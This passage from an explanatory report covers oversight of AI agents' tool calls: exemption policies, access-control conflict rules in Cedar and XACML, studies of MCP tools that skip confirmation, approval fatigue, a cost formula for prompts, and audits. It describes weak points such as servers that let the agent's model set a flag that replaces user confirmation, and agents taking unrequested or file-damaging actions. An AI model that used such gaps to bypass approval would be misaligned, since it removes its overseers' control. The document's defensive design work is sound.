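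Requiring a named authority to approve exemptions prevents a product team, or the agent itself, from lowering its own oversight. In AgenticRei's example of exporting regulated data, Joshi and colleagues name the trusted issuer in the policy, so a credential that only describes its holder as a compliance officer isn't enough. The drawback is that a team with a harmless new tool has to wait for someone else to approve its exemption.

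The end date addresses the gradual loosening of controls. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relax an agent's confirmation requirements a little at a time, until the agent has high-risk powers but is still governed like a cautious pilot, without anyone having decided that it should be. Microsoft recommends starting with strict controls and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. A firm can follow that advice and avoid the problem if somebody signs each relaxation and it expires unless they renew it. If they forget, the agent triggers extra confirmation prompts. Owners are more likely to renew exemptions out of habit, so a renewal should require fresh evidence, such as an audit of recent calls.

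In Cedar, an exemption with an end date is safer written as a permission than as an "unless" clause in a prohibition. Cedar's documentation shows how a rule can test the current time, and a rule that refers to a missing attribute doesn't match. For example, one rule could permit deletions of regenerable files before 1 March, and another could permit any deletion a person has approved. If the application doesn't send the time, the first rule doesn't match and the call needs approval. If the exemption were an "unless" clause, a missing time could disable the prohibition.

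### Conflict rules from access control

Access control, the part of computer security that decides who may use which files, has long needed exceptions to rules about groups. For example, an administrator may want to give a thousand users access to a file but exclude Bob. *Access Control*, by Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, compares ways to settle the resulting conflicts between permissions and denials. These methods can be applied to oversight by treating "may run without approval" as a permission and "needs approval" as a denial.

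| Conflict rule | clear_build_cache | purge_old_backups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial wins | Level 2 | Level 2 | Permissions can't create exceptions |
| Most specific wins | Level 0 | No answer | Unrelated classes can't override each other |
| Explicit priority | Level 0 if someone ranks the exception higher | Level 2 if someone ranks deletion above maintenance | Someone has to foresee each conflict |
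| First match | Level 0 if the exception comes first | The level of whichever rule comes first | Every new rule has to go in the right place |

When rules conflict, other systems apply the most recent one or the one set by the more senior person. If the most recent rule applies, a routine edit to MaintenanceJob could remove the approval requirement for the purge. Seniority works better if the security team sets the level on DeleteData, because a product team then can't override it.

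Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati conclude that no rule suits every situation but note that an organisation can combine them. It could let the most specific rule win and, where that gives no answer, let the denial win. This combination correctly gives the cache level 0 and the purge level 2.

They also describe a stricter version of specificity, in which an exception counts only along the paths that pass through it. This helps when an agent clears the browser cache on a laptop under legal hold. The call is a deletion by two paths, since it removes temporary files and also deletes from a held device. The exception for temporary files affects only the first path, so the 2 from DeleteData still applies through the second. The denial then wins, and a person has to approve the call. On an ordinary laptop, the call is also in DeleteFromLaptop, which inherits the 2 in the same way, so a person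 gets a needless prompt, but that is a smaller mistake than deleting material under legal hold.

Real policy languages differ in how much choice they offer. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language*, a standard known as XACML, lets the author of a policy choose how to combine its rules. Suppose one rule denies unapproved deletions and another permits maintenance jobs:

- Under "deny-overrides", the purge waits for approval.
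- Under "permit-overrides", it runs.
- Under "first-applicable", the result depends on which rule comes first.

Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list a fourth option in version 3.0, "only-one-applicable", which returns an error if more than one policy applies. This option comes closest to a reasoner that reports conflicts, but the 2024 draft of version 4.0 removes it. An organisation using version 4.0 could rely on "deny-overrides" for a safe level, but it would need a separate check to detect conflicts between rules.

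Cedar always lets prohibitions win and denies whatever no policy permits, and users can't change either rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has proved that Cedar follows both rules and that the order of the policies never affects the result. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the same rules to agents' tool calls, with conditions that can test a call's arguments. When there are only two outcomes, letting denials win is the same as taking the maximum, so Cedar also makes the purge wait.

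### Requiring approval for every tool without a safe label

An application needs a default for tools that nobody has classified, and Yao and colleagues measured how much the choice of default matters. In the Model Context Protocol, a person can be asked to confirm a call by either the server that offers the tool or the host, which is the application that runs the agent.

For the servers, the researchers took the 200 most-starred of 17,554 eligible code repositories from the official registry, plus 800 chosen at random from the rest. Their weighted estimate is that about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. They found 168 tools that prompt the user for confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the prompt, 38 of these don't run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a flag that the agent's own model can set in place of the user's confirmation.

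Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source projects as hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. AI coding agents traced what happens in each project when an agent calls an ordinary tool under default settings. A second agent from a different vendor retraced 20 of the projects and reached the same result each time. None of the toolkits and only nine of the applications had an approval step or another general check. Labelling a tool as destructive had no effect in 39 of the 41 projects.

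MCP servers and clients each tend to leave confirmation to the other. For example, the developers of one server for mapping software say it skips its own check "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Yao and colleagues estimated the combined effect by pairing 269 destructive tools with each application and checking whether a person would have to approve each call. They then calculated how the result would change under other defaults.

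| Default | Destructive pairs that run without enforced approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

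Prompting for every tool without a safe label is by far the most effective change that still lets the tools run. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their authors labelled as safe. But prompts for harmless tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs. A search program had flagged these tools as possibly destructive, so the share for ordinary tools could differ, but it would still be large because between a quarter and four-fifths of tools have no annotation, depending on the sample.

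The percentages count pairs of tools and applications, not calls that people made, so an application with millions of users counts the same as one with a thousand. Users can also change the defaults. The percentages also depend on which applications are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source products, based on their documentation, the share without approval under current defaults fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

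### Approval fatigue

Extra prompts only protect people who read them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at approval requests.

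Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative.

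One reason for the poor scrutiny is that prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

Habit is probably another reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' code approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They may have learned to trust the agents, but trust alone wouldn't explain this pattern.

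Yan's user study suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group, who first wrote rules for four categories, saw only 10.9 prompts on average but blocked fewer of the seven. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already settled the risky decisions. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the group with rules and each person's rules determined which prompts they saw.

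Three changes look more promising than simply asking less:

- **Contain the action.** A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving sandboxed commands automatically cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.
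- **Show the effect.** Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to wave through four of the seven kinds of action. A prompt for a deletion could likewise list the files it would remove.
- **Add an automatic check.** In Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands, people caught 13.6%. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, an automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

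A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands is useful for raising oversight levels, because the other rules still apply to the commands it misses. If it replaces human approval, those commands run. It still did far better than the people in Anthropic's study, so an organisation whose reviewers are equally inattentive may be safer with the classifier than with approval prompts alone.

Approval records are also poor evidence for lowering a class's oversight level. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If people approve every call in a class, the calls may be harmless, or people may be approving them without reading the prompts.

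### When a prompt is worth its cost

Comparing two expected losses gives the trade-off between prompts and harm. As before, *p* is the chance that a call is harmful, *H* is the loss if the harm occurs, *d* is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful call, and *c* is the loss from asking.

1. If the call runs without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *H*.
2. If a person reviews it, the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*, because the reviewer misses some harmful calls.
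3. Asking is better when *p* × *H* is greater than *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves *p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

For a reviewer who never misses anything, *d* is 1 and the rule is simply to ask when the chance of harm times its cost exceeds the cost of asking. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At 60 dollars an hour, that is 13 cents. With some invented risks, the rule gives these results:

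| Call | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Decision at 13 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a cache after a program has checked every target | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 cent | Run |
| Clearing a cache with unchecked targets | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 | Ask |
| Purging old backups | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | Ask |

The first two calls have the same class and the same possible loss. Only the check on the targets makes it reasonable to skip the prompt, which supports making exemptions depend on such checks.

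If reviewers are inattentive and catch only 5% of harmful calls, asking is worthwhile only when the expected loss is above 2.60 dollars, so the formula no longer supports a prompt for the unchecked cache. The call is no safer, but a prompt is a poor safeguard for it. The organisation needs another one, such as a program that checks the targets.

The 13-cent estimate also leaves out fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from 17% to 5%. If that fall is steady over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers the share by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose the risky calls in the rest of a session have a total expected loss of 200 dollars. One needless prompt then adds 0.0024 × 200 = 48 cents to the expected loss, nearly four times the cost of the reviewer's time. Needless prompts therefore cost the most in sessions that also contain dangerous calls.

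The hardest number to estimate is *p*. After *n* runs without harm, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for *p* at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the possible loss is $10,000 and the reviewer is perfect, skipping a 13-cent prompt is justified only when *p* is below about 1 in 77,000, which would take about 230,000 harmless runs to show. Few classes have such a record, which is another reason to base exemptions on a mechanism, such as a tested backup that reduces *H* or a check that reduces *p*.

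Expected losses can also understate disasters. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 million dollars counts as one cent, but nobody can estimate a chance that small. For harms the organisation couldn't survive, a fixed approval requirement is more sensible than the formula.

### Regression tests and audits

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a taxonomy, the tests can be a list of protected conclusions, which must stay the same whenever somebody edits it:

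- Dropping a table of customer orders needs approval.
- Purging old backups needs approval, even from a store that may keep versions.
- A new subclass of DeleteTemporaryFiles with nothing else recorded needs approval.
- Clearing a build cache doesn't need approval if a program has checked its targets.

Before an edit takes effect, a program recomputes each conclusion and rejects the edit if any has changed. SecureGARD runs similar checks when it learns new rules. The last test on the list is needed because a taxonomy that required approval for everything would pass all the others. Raise-only inheritance reduces the work, since new classes and links can't lower an existing level. Most of the risk is in edits that remove a link, lower a recorded level or add an exemption.

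Placement needs its own tests, and an organisation could copy the method Yao and colleagues used. They edited 20 tools so that they knew the right label for each, for example by moving the code that skips confirmation somewhere harder to see. They also left four tools unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Their two labelling models got all 54 right. An organisation could change a tool that archives files so that it deletes them, then check that the tool's class changes too.

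Tests cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so an organisation also has to audit calls that ran without approval. Reviewers should take a random sample and judge each call by what it did, without first seeing its class. If 1% of level 0 calls should have had a higher level, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is one in 10,000, the sample has to be about 30,000 for the same chance, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from exempted calls and from tools that could do serious damage.

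The audit has to include tools that looked harmless, because auditing only the tools that Yao and colleagues' search program flagged would have missed 265 of the 319 destructive ones.

Audits seem to be rare in practice. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records actions, but only six clearly explained where someone could stop an action, and only two how to recover from one. Developers may have controls they don't describe publicly.

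An auditor also needs to know which rules applied at the time. AgenticRei stores a fingerprint of the current policy with every decision, so an auditor can find the version that permitted a call. But it doesn't record the values that the rules tested, so the auditor can't always reproduce the decision. For deletions, those values would include the list of targets and the result of each check.

### Errors, rules and remaining weaknesses

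Each kind of misclassification needs its own rule, and each rule leaves some errors or costs.

| Error | Rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No class fits the call | Require approval until someone adds a class | New kinds of tool cause many prompts |
| Placement misses a class | Audit a random sample of calls that ran without approval | Some harmful calls run before an audit finds the mistake |
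| A tool has a false label or description | Never lower a level because of a label alone | Someone has to check the code or the effects |
| A command affects more than the user asked for | Check the targets just before the call runs | The targets can change after the check |
| Unrelated classes conflict | Take the highest level | Harmless combinations need approval |
| A redundant link changes the result | Take the highest level | Removing a link can still lower a level |
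| Doubt about one attribute removes a restriction | Take the riskier value | One common doubt can cause many prompts |
| An exception spreads to later subclasses | Exempt calls by checked facts, not by class | The condition may leave out a fact that matters |
| An exception cancels unrelated safeguards | Let each exemption cancel one named rule | Authors may combine several safeguards in one rule |
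| An exception outlives its reason | Require a named owner and an end date | The owner may renew it out of habit |
| The computation doesn't finish | Require approval | Attackers can cause floods of prompts |
| Harm builds up over many calls | Keep running totals | Totals may miss harm spread across several agents |
| A reviewer approves without reading | Use fewer and clearer prompts, with an automatic check | The check misses some dangerous calls |
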